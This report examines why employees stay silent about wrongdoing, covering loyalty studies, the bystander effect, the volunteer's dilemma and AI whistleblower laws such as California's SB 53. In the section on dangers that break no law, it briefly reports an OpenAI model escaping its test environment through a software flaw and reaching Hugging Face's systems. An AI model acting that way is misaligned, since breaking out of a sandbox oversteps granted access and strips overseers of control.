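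An engineer who has no attachment to the charity can take another job and forget about the wells. One who loves working there has to live with the false tests or do something about them. Hirschman recognized that some loyal members stay and suffer in silence because they expect things to get better. His argument explains why a loyal person would want the problem fixed, but it does not show that she would accuse a friend to fix it.

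*On Being Both With Us and Against Us* (2008), by the psychologist Dominic Packer, examines when loyal members of a group speak up. According to his normative conflict model, people break a group's norms (its shared expectations about behavior) either because they have distanced themselves from the group or because they want to change the norms. People who identify strongly with a group usually conform, but the model predicts that they will dissent when a norm conflicts with another standard they consider important, particularly if they think the norm harms the group.

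*Loyal Deviance* (Packer and Chasteen, 2010) reports four studies that support the model. In one, people recalled past disagreements in their groups, and those who identified strongly with the group said they had spoken up for its sake. In experiments, strongly identified members were willing to dissent when they reflected on how a norm could harm the group. Packer also reported, in a 2009 article listed by the Group Processes Lab, that strongly identified members dissented about collective problems while weakly identified members stayed silent. By this reasoning, some of the officers who are proudest of the police would be among the most likely to challenge a police code of silence.

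The model's prediction is less clear when wrongdoing helps the organization and hurts outsiders. GM's ignition switch endangered drivers long before it damaged the company. An engineer who identified strongly with GM would have had a reason to object if she expected deaths from the switch to become public and ruin the company's reputation. If she expected them to stay hidden, she might have seen no harm to GM, and her dissent would have depended on whether safety was one of her own standards.

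Dissenters can also consider themselves more loyal than other members think they are. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) surveyed 340 Republicans who supported Donald Trump in the 2024 US presidential election and 89 who dissented by supporting the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris. The dissenters considered themselves more loyal to the party than the Trump supporters considered them.

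An employee who wants to report wrongdoing for her company's sake may face the same disagreement about what loyalty means, although a workplace is different from a party and reporting a crime is different from voting for a rival candidate. She may keep quiet because she expects colleagues to call her a traitor, even though she does not feel like one.

### Loyalty, honesty and competition

Hildreth and colleagues tested whether loyalty makes people more or less honest. In their first experiment, groups of three students spent ten minutes discussing either loyalty or globalization. Those who discussed loyalty also signed a pledge of loyalty to their group. Each student then searched 20 grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, and reported a score that determined how much the student and the rest of the group earned. The task appeared anonymous, but the researchers could check the reported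 scores against the worksheets.

Twenty percent of the students who had pledged loyalty exaggerated their scores, compared with 44 percent of the others. Later experiments gave similar results. In one, students completed word fragments before searching the grids, and 67 percent of the loyalty groups produced at least one word related to ethics, compared with 20 percent of the others. Hildreth and colleagues conclude that thinking about loyalty brings other virtues to mind, including honesty.

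They also asked 89 fraternity members and 90 students in class project groups to read about a hazing incident and rate how likely they would be to report it. More loyal participants said they were more likely to report, but loyalty explained only about 4 percent of the variation in those ratings among fraternity members and 6 percent among students in project groups. Part of this link may come from the questionnaire, which measured loyalty partly by asking whether participants expected fellow members to deal with suspected unethical behavior.

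The effect of loyalty on cheating changed when participants had to compete. In one study, fraternity members received a message from their president that either wished them luck or stressed that they were competing with two other houses for a bonus. An online experiment made the same comparison among strangers, some of whom had just pledged loyalty to one another.

| Setting | Loyal participants who cheated | Other participants who cheated |
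|---|---|---|
| Fraternities, competition not stressed | 23% | 55% |
| Fraternities, competition stressed | 66% | 42% |
| Online groups, competition not stressed | 31% | 65% |
| Online groups, competition stressed | 51% | 60% |

Loyal people cheated much more when the message stressed competition, which removed the honesty that came with loyalty. These two studies do not establish that competition made loyal people cheat more than other people. The difference in the fraternities could be due to chance (p = 0.083), and in the online groups the loyal participants cheated slightly less than the others.

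In 2023, the research-methods blog Data Colada published evidence of fraud in four other articles that Francesca Gino co-wrote. She has denied committing fraud. Gino probably did not collect the data for *Blind loyalty?*, because the sample sizes depended partly on grant money and class credits available to Hildreth, and most of the work took place at a West Coast university. Independent replication would still be valuable, especially because many of the groups were small.

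### When attachment leads to silence

Waytz and colleagues found that emphasizing loyalty over fairness made people less willing to report wrongdoing, while Hildreth and colleagues found that loyal people were more honest and more willing to report it. The results may differ because of what participants thought loyalty required. Waytz and colleagues had people argue that loyalty mattered more than fairness, then asked whether they would turn in a friend. Hildreth and colleagues mostly left it unclear what loyalty required, and the difference between loyal participants and others disappeared once they were told that their group needed to win.

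If this explanation is right, attachment is most likely to keep an employee silent when she can see that a report would hurt the person or group she cares about. In the well example, she can see this from the start because the wrongdoer is her closest friend. If he were a stranger in another office, personal loyalty would hardly matter, but she might still stay silent because she identifies with the charity and a major donor will choose between it and a rival within the week. Competition between companies, including frontier AI labs, could have a similar effect.

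Attachment is more likely to make her speak up if she thinks the wrongdoing will damage the charity, or if she cares most about the villagers. But commitment to the charity's purpose can also keep her silent. If no other charity drills wells in the region, she may decide that a scandal would leave more villagers without clean water than the false tests would poison. The federal survey found more reporting among people with greater concern for others, but it did not measure whether they considered their agency essential to helping others.

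### Internal and external reports

An employee who identifies with her organization has a reason to prefer an internal report, which could stop the wrongdoing without a public scandal. Earlier research cited by Dungan and colleagues is consistent with this, since external whistleblowers were less committed to their organizations and less worried about damaging them. But low commitment may result from earlier events. For example, an employee may stop caring about the organization after her managers ignore her first complaint, and then call a journalist.

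In the 2010 federal survey, neither loyalty nor concern for others predicted whether people reported internally or externally. People who reported were more likely to do so internally if they considered their organization fair or said their agency had taught them about their rights and how to report. People who identify with an organization may also judge it more favorably, so these associations could partly reflect identification, which the loyalty factor did not measure directly.

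Very few of the federal employees who reported wrongdoing bypassed internal channels. Of the 1,764 who reported, 1,405 did so only internally, 272 both internally and externally, and 87 only externally. Dungan and colleagues counted everyone who used both routes as an external reporter, so they mostly compared employees who reported only internally with employees who also reported externally. That comparison cannot show whether loyalty affects where people report first.

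## Silence when many people know

Suppose ten chemists at a drug company know that their supervisor repeats failed purity tests until a batch passes. After a year, none of them has told anyone who could stop it. One chemist expects a colleague to report it. Another sees that nobody else looks worried and concludes that repeating the tests must be allowed. Neither is afraid or trying to protect the supervisor, and each would probably have reported it if no one else had known.

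### Diffusion of responsibility and pluralistic ignorance

When several employees know about wrongdoing, each may leave the report to a colleague. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less duty to act because others could act instead. Employees may also be reassured by their colleagues' calm. This can lead to pluralistic ignorance, in which people who are privately worried each conclude from the others' behavior that nothing is wrong. Psychologists use both ideas to explain the bystander effect, the tendency of people to help less often when others are present. John Darley and Bibb Latané described the effect in 1968.

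Campos-Mercade (2020), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma explains the Bystander Effect*, discusses two further explanations. Evaluation apprehension is the fear of looking foolish after misreading a harmless situation. In strategic waiting, a person is willing to act but hopes someone else will do it first.

| Mechanism | What the chemist thinks | What might lead her to report |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | "This isn't my job more than anyone else's." | Having personal responsibility for the tests |
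| Strategic waiting | "I'll report it if nobody else does." | Learning that nobody else will |
| Pluralistic ignorance | "Nobody else is worried, so it's probably fine." | Learning that the others are worried too |
| Evaluation apprehension | "I'll look stupid if I'm wrong." | A way to ask in private |

A remedy for one cause of silence can make another worse. If a manager tells the chemist that nine colleagues share her concern, she learns that she was right to worry, but also that nine other people could report it.

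Pluralistic ignorance can mislead even someone who reasons carefully. Say the chemist is 70 percent sure that the repeated tests are a serious problem. She assumes that if they are, each colleague has a 20 percent chance of showing some concern, and that if they are harmless, nobody will show any. On these assumptions, seeing five calm colleagues should lower her confidence to 43 percent. Her arithmetic is correct, but if her colleagues hide their worries completely, they would look calm either way, and she should still be 70 percent sure.

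This mistake probably does not explain most of the silence that Milliken and colleagues found in their interviews, because most of the people who had kept quiet thought their coworkers were uneasy too.

### The bystander effect in employee voice

Hussain, Shu and colleagues proposed in *The voice bystander effect* (2019) that employees are less likely to raise an issue with managers when more of their coworkers know about it. They tested this in one workplace survey and two experiments. Maryland Smith Research summarizes these studies in *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019).

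In a survey of 132 employees and their managers at a Fortune 500 electronics company, employees were less willing to speak up about problems they thought were widely known. A survey alone cannot show that shared knowledge caused the reluctance, since a problem everyone knows about may also be an old one that managers have already ignored. Experiments with 163 undergraduates and 440 working adults found the same pattern.

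In all three studies, the result held after the researchers accounted for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. Shared knowledge therefore seems to discourage people from speaking up for reasons other than fear or futility, and an anti-retaliation law would do little about those reasons directly.

These studies concern voice in general rather than reports of misconduct. People may feel more personal responsibility for stopping a fraud than for mentioning a faulty printer. But they would also risk more by reporting the fraud, which gives them more reason to leave it to someone else.

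Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, used a laboratory game to study something closer to wrongdoing. One player proposed how to share a pot of money with the others. Only the proposer and one or two "insiders" knew how large the pot was, and an insider could pay to blow the whistle. Insiders had a selfish reason to do so when the pot was small, because the outsiders might otherwise reject a reasonable offer that looked stingy. When the pot was large, an insider who blew the whistle could only be acting for the outsiders' benefit.

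Close to 60 percent of insiders blew the whistle when nobody else could. When a second insider could do it and the pot was large, the share fell to 20 percent. If two insiders each have a 20 percent chance of disclosing and decide independently, at least one will disclose 36 percent of the time, so the outsiders were better off with a single insider. There was no such drop when the pot was small. Witnesses who are also victims, such as employees whose wages the company is stealing, may therefore be less inclined to leave the report to others.

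### The volunteer's dilemma

Even people who feel fully responsible can stay silent if each hopes to avoid the burden of reporting. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analyzed this problem as a game in which one volunteer is enough to benefit everyone.

Suppose that *n* witnesses each decide, without consulting one another, whether to report. Anyone who reports loses *c*, and everyone gains *b* if at least one person reports, where *b* is larger than *c*. A lone witness would report, because she gains *b* − *c* by doing so and nothing by staying silent. With several witnesses, each would prefer to report if nobody else will and to stay silent otherwise, so her best choice depends on what the others do.

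If the witnesses are identical and cannot coordinate, the natural solution is one in which all of them stay silent with the same probability, *q*. This is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, and it follows in four steps:

1. A witness who reports gets *b* − *c* for certain.
2. A witness who stays silent gets *b* unless all the others are silent too, which happens with probability *q*^(*n*−1). On average she gets *b*(1 − *q*^(*n*−1)).
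3. She will leave the choice to chance only if both options are equally good, which requires *q*^(*n*−1) = *c*/*b*, or *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)).
4. The chance that all *n* stay silent is *q*^*n*, which equals (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

The table shows the results when reporting costs half as much as each person would gain from it.

| Witnesses | Chance that a given witness reports | Chance that nobody reports |
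|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 29% | 35% |
| 5 | 16% | 42% |
| 10 | 7% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.7% | 50% |

The first few extra witnesses account for most of the increase in the chance that nobody reports. As the group grows, that chance approaches *c*/*b*, here 50 percent, and never exceeds it. Each witness also gains nothing on average by waiting for someone else to report, because her average payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as if she had reported herself.

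In the model, legal protection lowers *c*, the cost of reporting. If it halved *c*, the chance that ten witnesses would all stay silent would fall from 46 to 21 percent. But if employees also came to think that a report was half as likely to succeed, *b* would halve too, and the chance that all ten would stay silent would return to 46 percent.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

Witnesses can wait for someone else to act first. Campos-Mercade ran an experiment in which one participant lost money every second until a bystander paid to stop the loss. Most lone bystanders helped immediately. With two bystanders, most waited several seconds, and with four they waited longer. He attributes the delay to strategic waiting, because a weaker sense of duty could explain why fewer people help but not why the helpers delay. At work this waiting could last for months, because a witness often cannot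 see whether a colleague has made a confidential report.

Witnesses can also talk to one another. If the ten chemists agree that one of them will report, the others have no reason to report too, and she has no reason to back out as long as she believes they will stay silent. But they may argue about who it should be, because that person alone will bear the consequences. Asking a colleague about the tests can also be risky if he might tell the supervisor.

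Employees who know about the same wrongdoing could share the burden of reporting it. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), the burden of volunteering falls steeply as more people volunteer, and if it is low enough to begin with, larger groups can be more likely to act. Ten chemists who sign one letter are harder to dismiss than one. Employees at AI companies have written such letters, which a later section covers. Coworkers also deal with each other repeatedly. *On the repeated volunteer's dilemma with equal cost sharing* (2026) shows that they can keep cooperating if they care enough about the future and cooperation would end once anyone failed to do their part.

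The model also assumes that one report is enough. If a manager would dismiss a single complaint as a personal grudge, each witness may wait for someone else to report first. Some reporting systems address this by holding a report until another arrives.

Finally, people may not calculate in this way at all. For *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size* (2025), Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter hired more than 2,000 people on a German online labor market to rate user comments for hate speech. After the first batch, they asked for one volunteer per team to rate a second batch. If anybody volunteered, everyone on the team would get a €0.90 bonus.

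Among people whose bonus depended only on their own choice, 68 percent volunteered. In teams of 3, 30 and 300, where one volunteer was enough, the rate was between 51 and 55 percent. Being able to rely on others reduced volunteering, but the number of others made no clear difference. At those rates, a team of 300 would have over 150 volunteers.

The researchers suspected that people ignored team size because the work was useful, and tested this with 338 more participants. When they told participants that nobody would use the extra ratings, volunteering fell from 72 percent in teams of 3 to 55 percent in teams of 30. When they stressed that the ratings mattered, it fell from 73 to 64 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. The sample is too small, and the two drops too similar, to establish that the usefulness of the work explains why people ignored team size. Volunteering also meant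 about 15 minutes of dull work, a much smaller sacrifice than accusing one's supervisor.

### Whether more witnesses make a report more likely

One objection is that a larger group is more likely to include an unusually brave or stubborn person, and one is enough. Most of the laboratory evidence supports this. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that groups with no volunteer became rarer, contrary to the theory. In *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, people gave less when others could also give, yet the recipient ended up with more. Campos-Mercade found that bystanders waited longer in larger groups, but victims still got help sooner and more often. About 30 percent of his participants never helped, and a larger group was less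 likely to consist entirely of such people.

Campos-Mercade (2020), in *When are groups less moral than individuals?*, worked out when the objection holds. He changed the model so that only some people value the outcome enough to pay the cost, and everyone knows how common such people are. Applied to ten witnesses, with *c*/*b* again at 0.5 for those who are willing, his model gives these results:

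| Share who would report if alone | Chance that a lone witness stays silent | Chance that all ten stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 60% |
| 30% | 70% | 46% |
| 90% | 10% | 46% |

People willing to report wrongdoing do so when they are rare, because they know they can't count on anyone else. Once they are common, each relies on the others to report, which exactly cancels the advantage of having more of them. A group therefore does worse than a lone witness only where most people would report alone.

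He found the same pattern in an experiment where participants could pay €3 to give another person €5, and in 80 earlier studies of bystanders. In 60 percent of those studies, the person in need was more likely to get help from a group than from a lone bystander. Help became more likely from a lone bystander when about 80 percent of people would help alone.

In the large workforce surveys, between 43 and 64 percent of witnesses reported misconduct. That is well below the 80 percent tipping point, which suggests that extra witnesses usually make disclosure more likely. But many of those witnesses were not the only ones who saw the misconduct, so the share who would have reported alone may be higher. The tipping point also varies with the situation. In the whistleblowing game that Choo and colleagues ran, only about 60 percent disclosed when alone, yet adding a second insider made disclosure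 less likely.

The objection is also weaker when everyone has the same reason to stay silent. Suppose half of employees would report a fraud. If each person's willingness were independent of the others', and nobody relied on anyone else to report, ten witnesses would all stay silent about once in 1,000 cases. If willingness depended entirely on whether their shared manager was vindictive, all ten would stay silent half the time, and adding ten more witnesses under the same manager would not change that.

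### How silence becomes normal

The online workers who thought a teammate was more likely to volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma people who expect others to act should do less. Perhaps they did not want to seem selfish. Hillenbrand and colleagues measured these expectations but did not control them, so the workers may also have assumed that others would behave as they did.

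If employees see reporting as something one does when others do it, silence can sustain itself. People see no reports, conclude that they aren't expected to report, and reinforce that belief among their colleagues by staying silent. Individual choices could add up to organizational silence in this way. Speaking up can also spread. In *Every voice has its bright and dark sides*, a study that tracked people's experiences and an experiment both linked seeing a coworker speak up with feeling inspired and then speaking up oneself.

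ScienceBlog's *The Power of Silence in Open Secrets Shapes Workplaces, Communities* describes an argument by the philosopher Sam Berstler that an open secret may become harder to raise the longer it lasts. A chemist who reports the repeated tests in the first week accuses only the supervisor. If she reports them after three years, she also exposes her own silence and that of nine colleagues, some of whom may have signed the results.

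Newcomers are the most likely to find the practice strange but have the least confidence in their judgment. Some of the people Milliken and colleagues interviewed gave their inexperience or short tenure as a reason for staying silent. A chemist who joins in the third year sees ten experienced colleagues repeat failed tests without comment, and learns to do the same. After those ten leave, the remaining staff may not know that anyone ever thought the practice was wrong.

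## Why a legal right often fails to change the decision

Legal protection can change an employee's decision only if it covers what she has seen, she knows about it, and she expects it to prevent or repair the harm she fears. The first requirement is especially hard to meet in AI companies, because many of the dangers that worry their staff don't involve breaking the law.

### Dangers that break no law

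Most American whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, so they may not protect an employee who warns of a danger that breaks no clear rule. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) give a recent example in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. During a cybersecurity evaluation, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an engineer had foreseen this and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because she might not have been able to name a rule that the test would break. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger", but only from government employees.

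As of December 2026, California and the European Union have rules that apply to staff at AI developers, and a bill is pending in Congress.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, applied to the AI Act | US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 | Proposed |
| People protected | All employees for violations, but only some for dangers | Employees, contractors, suppliers, job applicants and others | Employees, plus contractors in a 2026 version |
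| Dangers that break no law | Only catastrophic ones | Not covered | Covered if "substantial and specific" |

SB 53 applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, an AI model with a very large amount of computing power. It protects warnings about a danger only when they come from a "covered employee", which the statute (reproduced by FindLaw) defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, meaning that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model would have to give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape the control of its developer or user.

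The engineer who foresaw the escape would fit the last of these descriptions. But she would also need reasonable cause to believe that the escape could cause harm on that scale, which is hard to judge before it happens. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by a legal research institute, notes that a risk of 49 deaths would not qualify. A cyberattack that a person directed the model to carry out would not qualify either, however large.

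An employee might not know whether California's AI safety law covers her. LawAI notes that a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one could include only the safety staff who deal with catastrophic risks. A court may eventually settle the question, but an employee who has to decide this week cannot wait for that. Oakland Privacy had supported an early draft of the law for its broad whistleblower provisions. The group's Tracy Rosenberg told San Francisco Public Press, for *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, that legislators had narrowed those provisions to certain people and certain threats.

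SB 53 protects employees more readily when they can point to a violation. It requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and forbids them to make materially false statements about those risks. It protects any employee who reasonably believes that her company has broken these rules and reports it to the authorities. For example, if the company had promised in its plan to isolate risky tests from the internet, the engineer could report the broken promise instead of trying to prove how many people an escape might harm.

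The EU directive protects more people, but for AI it covers only breaches of the law. Since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly protected reports of violations of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. In a guide for potential whistleblowers, Koivula and Koch give a powerful general-purpose model with inadequate cybersecurity as an example of a violation. They consider it unclear whether the protection extends to risks from a model that a company uses only internally. This matters because a developer may use a model for months before releasing it.

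Many employees of the leading AI companies also fall outside the directive. According to a guide by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a support organization, protection from retaliation applies to people whose contracts are under EU law. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract would not qualify. She could still use the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which accepts anonymous reports from people professionally connected to AI providers, but she would have to rely on anonymity for protection.

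The federal bill would close much of this gap. Six US senators, three from each party, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. Its definition of an "AI violation" includes any failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The engineer would not have to name a broken rule or estimate the number of deaths. She would still have to show that the danger was specific, which could exclude a general worry that AI development is moving too fast.

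In June 2026, two of the sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. By mid-October, the House had passed its version of the bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). The whistleblower protections do not appear to have become law by early December. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that members had not agreed on AI rules and that President Trump still opposed regulation.

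### Knowing about the protection

Workers often misjudge their legal rights, and sometimes overestimate them. The law professor Pauline Kim surveyed unemployed workers in Missouri for *Bargaining with Imperfect Information* (1997) and found that about nine in ten wrongly believed it was illegal to fire someone out of personal dislike. In most of the United States, an employer can fire a worker for any reason not prohibited by law or contract.

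An employee who makes this mistake thinks she is safer than she is, which should make her more willing to report wrongdoing, so widespread ignorance of the law does not by itself explain why employees stay silent. But Kim's survey is nearly 30 years old, and its question about personal dislike does not show how many people know about whistleblower laws.

Some witnesses also stay silent because they do not know how to report wrongdoing, but few of the silent federal employees in the 1992 survey said they did not know whom to tell.

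An employee may also know about a law without realizing it applies to her. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that experts think existing laws could protect AI workers better than those workers believe. For instance, protections for people who report financial irregularities might help an employee who can frame her concern to fit them. An engineer worried about an exaggerated safety claim would have to recognize that it may also have misled investors. Few engineers would see this without a lawyer, and consulting one is a large step for someone still deciding whether to report.

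SB 53 is meant to make protection better known. According to the text at FindLaw, developers must either display a notice of employees' rights at every workplace or send each covered employee a written notice at least once a year and have the employee acknowledge it. Staff may learn from a notice that the law exists, but the notice cannot resolve doubts about who counts as a covered employee.

### When a promise of protection frightens people

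Publicizing protection may also remind people of the retaliation they could face. James Wainberg and Stephen Perreault tested this in *Whistleblowing in Audit Firms* (2016), an experiment with 68 graduate auditing students who had worked as auditors for about a year on average. The American Accounting Association's *Emphasizing protections against retaliation inhibits whistleblowing, new research suggests* describes the design and results.

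The students read about an auditor who discovers that the partner in charge of a project has clearly violated professional rules. The auditor's firm has an anonymous hotline for reporting misconduct. Half the students read only a short description of the hotline. The others also read that people who used it would not suffer retaliation, including "threatening behavior, harassment, loss of job or promotion", and that anyone who did should report it to their direct supervisor or the human resources department.

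The students then rated how likely the auditor was to report the partner, on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.97 with the short description and 5.09 with the promise of protection. The promise also raised the perceived risk of reporting by about 25 percent. Wainberg says in *Words To Assure Protection for Whistleblowers Can Evoke Fear* (Hellegaard, 2016) that a list of protections is really a list of "things that can go wrong".

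The longer text differed from the shorter one in several ways, so the list of punishments may not have caused the whole effect. Telling an auditor to take complaints about retaliation to a direct supervisor could itself have discouraged reporting, since the supervisor might be the one retaliating. The promise of protection may also have led some students to doubt that the hotline was really anonymous, since anonymous reporters should not need it.

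The experiment was small, and it measured predictions about a fictional auditor rather than reports of real misconduct. The students had just read the policy, whereas an employee who discovers a fraud may not have seen her company's policy for months. The wording also came from an employer, and people might trust a right they can enforce in court more than a company's promise.

Wainberg and Perreault suggested stating the ban on retaliation without a vivid list of punishments, and publicizing cases in which employees reported wrongdoing successfully. A developer could follow this advice in its SB 53 notice, because the statute requires a clear notice of rights but not a description of every way a manager might retaliate.

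### Which acts count as retaliation

An employee who knows that the law covers her report may still not know whether it covers the punishment she fears. The leading American case is *Burlington Northern v. White*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2006. Sheila White operated a forklift at a railroad yard in Tennessee, where she was the only woman in her department. After she complained about her supervisor's sexist remarks, the railroad moved her to harder and dirtier work on the tracks at the same pay. It later suspended her without pay for 37 days over Christmas, then found she had done nothing wrong and paid her the lost wages.

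The railroad argued that neither the transfer nor the suspension had really harmed the employee. The Court disagreed and held that retaliation includes any action that might have "dissuaded a reasonable worker from making or supporting a charge of discrimination". A transfer can meet this test even without a pay cut. An unpaid suspension can meet it even if the employer later reverses it, because many people would not risk a month without wages.

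The test also covers some informal retaliation. The Court said that failing to invite an employee to lunch is normally trivial, but that excluding her from a weekly training lunch important to her career might well count. By this reasoning, the accountant whose manager stops inviting her to the planning meeting might have a claim. However, the Court excluded petty slights and bad manners, and said that snubbing by supervisors and coworkers usually does not count. Being ignored by other employees was the most common form of retaliation in the 2023 ECI survey.

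*Burlington Northern* interpreted Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, but courts have applied its test to other statutes, including the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report fraud. In one case under that act, the energy services company Halliburton told Anthony Menendez's colleagues that he had reported its accounting to regulators, and they began to avoid him. In 2014, eight years after he complained to the Labor Department, a federal appeals court ruled that exposing him this way was retaliation and upheld an award of $30,000.

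The EU directive names more kinds of harm. Koivula and Koch list intimidation, a withheld promotion, a transfer of duties and damage to reputation, as well as dismissal and demotion. The longer list helps an employee only if she can connect the harm to her report.

### Proving the reason for a punishment

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, so the outcome of a case often depends on what each side has to prove. Suppose a manager dismisses an analyst who has missed two deadlines and complained of discrimination. Under Title VII, she has to show that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. She loses if the missed deadlines alone would have led to her dismissal.

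Sarbanes-Oxley sets an easier test for the employee. She only has to show that her report was a contributing factor in her dismissal, even if the deadlines also mattered. The employer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway. SB 53 uses the same test. Under the EU directive, the employer has to show that the punishment had nothing to do with the report.

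Leora Eisenstadt and Jennifer Pacella found that judges often praise people who report financial fraud but are skeptical of those who report discrimination, according to Temple University's summary of their research, *The Whistleblower Perception Problem in Judicial Imagination and Treatment*. They attribute the difference more to judges' attitudes than to the laws themselves, so an employee could not learn about it by reading a statute.

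The dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, in early January 2026 shows why motive is hard to establish. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content. According to a Wall Street Journal article in The Currency, *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence and told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

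Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, stress that OpenAI dismissed her within weeks of her objections. That timing is consistent with both retaliation and OpenAI's account, because an employee who objects to a product can still face a genuine complaint from a colleague. Better evidence would include when the colleague first complained, how OpenAI had treated other employees after similar complaints, and whether the people who decided to dismiss her had discussed her objections. OpenAI would hold most of that evidence, and a court could order the company to produce it only after she had sued.

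Public accounts do not establish which version is true or whether a whistleblower law would have applied. Objecting internally to a lawful product may not count as reporting a violation, and erotic content falls well outside SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk. But her objections reportedly included child safety concerns, which might have raised legal issues, depending on what she said.

A colleague who believes that OpenAI punished Beiermeister for speaking up may keep her own concerns to herself, even if OpenAI's account is accurate. But if the law treated every dismissal after an objection as retaliation, an employee facing discipline for real misconduct could protect himself by raising a concern first.

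### How often employees win

Richard Moberly examined the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley cases in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees take their complaints first to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency, and can then ask an administrative judge to hear the case. Moberly found that employees won 3.6 percent of the cases OSHA decided and 6.5 percent of those the judges decided, although commentators had praised the act as unusually strong, partly because of its lenient rule on proof.

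He concluded that officials had often read the act's coverage strictly and sometimes misapplied its burden of proof. Some employees lost because they missed the filing deadline, then 90 days, or worked for a company the act didn't cover. Congress has since extended the deadline to 180 days and widened the coverage.

OSHA's later statistics look better, with a positive outcome in about 20 percent of the Sarbanes-Oxley complaints filed between 2006 and 2016. But OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes, while Moberly's figures cover only cases that ended in a decision, so comparing the two doesn't show how much employees' chances improved. Win rates are also a poor guide to how often employers retaliate, because employers tend to settle the strongest claims and some of the claims that fail have no merit.

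Even a strong case can take many years. UBS, a Swiss bank, dismissed Trevor Murray in 2012 after he told his supervisor that colleagues were pressing him to slant his research for clients. A jury awarded him nearly $1 million in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the verdict because the judge had not required the jury to find that UBS intended to retaliate. In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires no such proof. The appeals court overturned the verdict again in 2025 because of another flaw in the jury's instructions and ordered a new trial, so Murray still had no final judgment thirteen years after losing his job.

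SB 53 offers a faster remedy by letting a judge order an employer to stop retaliating while the case is under way. The judge must consider whether the retaliation would discourage other employees from speaking up. But LawAI notes that the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation. A large developer, which by definition has revenue of more than $500 million a year, earns that much revenue in under 11 minutes. The risk of paying damages in a lawsuit is a greater deterrent.

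Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* explains that the federal bill would give employees double back pay, reinstatement and compensation for other damage. Employers could not use contracts to waive these rights or require private arbitration. These remedies could make up for much of the lost income, but a court cannot make former colleagues trust the employee again.

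### How protection changes the cost of reporting

A law can help an employee without changing her decision. Suppose an engineer discovers that her company has hidden a failed safety test. If she reports it, she expects a 20 percent chance of formal retaliation, such as dismissal, that would cost her $300,000. She also expects a 50 percent chance of informal retaliation that would cost her $100,000 through slower promotion and a damaged reputation.

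1. Before the law, formal retaliation adds 20% × $300,000 = $60,000 to the expected cost of reporting, and informal retaliation adds 50% × $100,000 = $50,000. The total is $110,000.
2. The law halves the chance of formal retaliation to 10 percent, which lowers that part of the cost to $30,000.
3. If she does suffer formal retaliation, the law gives her a 30 percent chance of full compensation. Her expected loss from it is therefore 70% × $30,000 = $21,000.
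4. The law does nothing about informal retaliation, which still costs $50,000. The new total is $71,000.

The law removes almost two-thirds of the expected harm from formal retaliation but only about a third of the total expected harm. Whether the employee reports also depends on how much she wants the company to correct the problem and how likely her report is to achieve this. If she treats the decision as a calculation, she will report when the value she places on the correction, multiplied by the chance of achieving it, exceeds the expected harm.

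| Chance that the report works | Value she must place on the correction, without the law | With the law |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1,100,000 | $710,000 |
| 50% | $220,000 | $142,000 |

If she values the correction at $300,000, she stays silent at a 10 percent chance of success and reports at a 50 percent chance, whether or not the law exists. The law changes her decision only if her valuation falls between the two figures in the same row. In this example, raising the chance of success from 10 to 50 percent would encourage her more than passing the law would. Even a law that eliminated formal retaliation would leave her with an expected cost of $50,000, so at a 10 percent chance of success she would have to value the correction at $500,000 to report.

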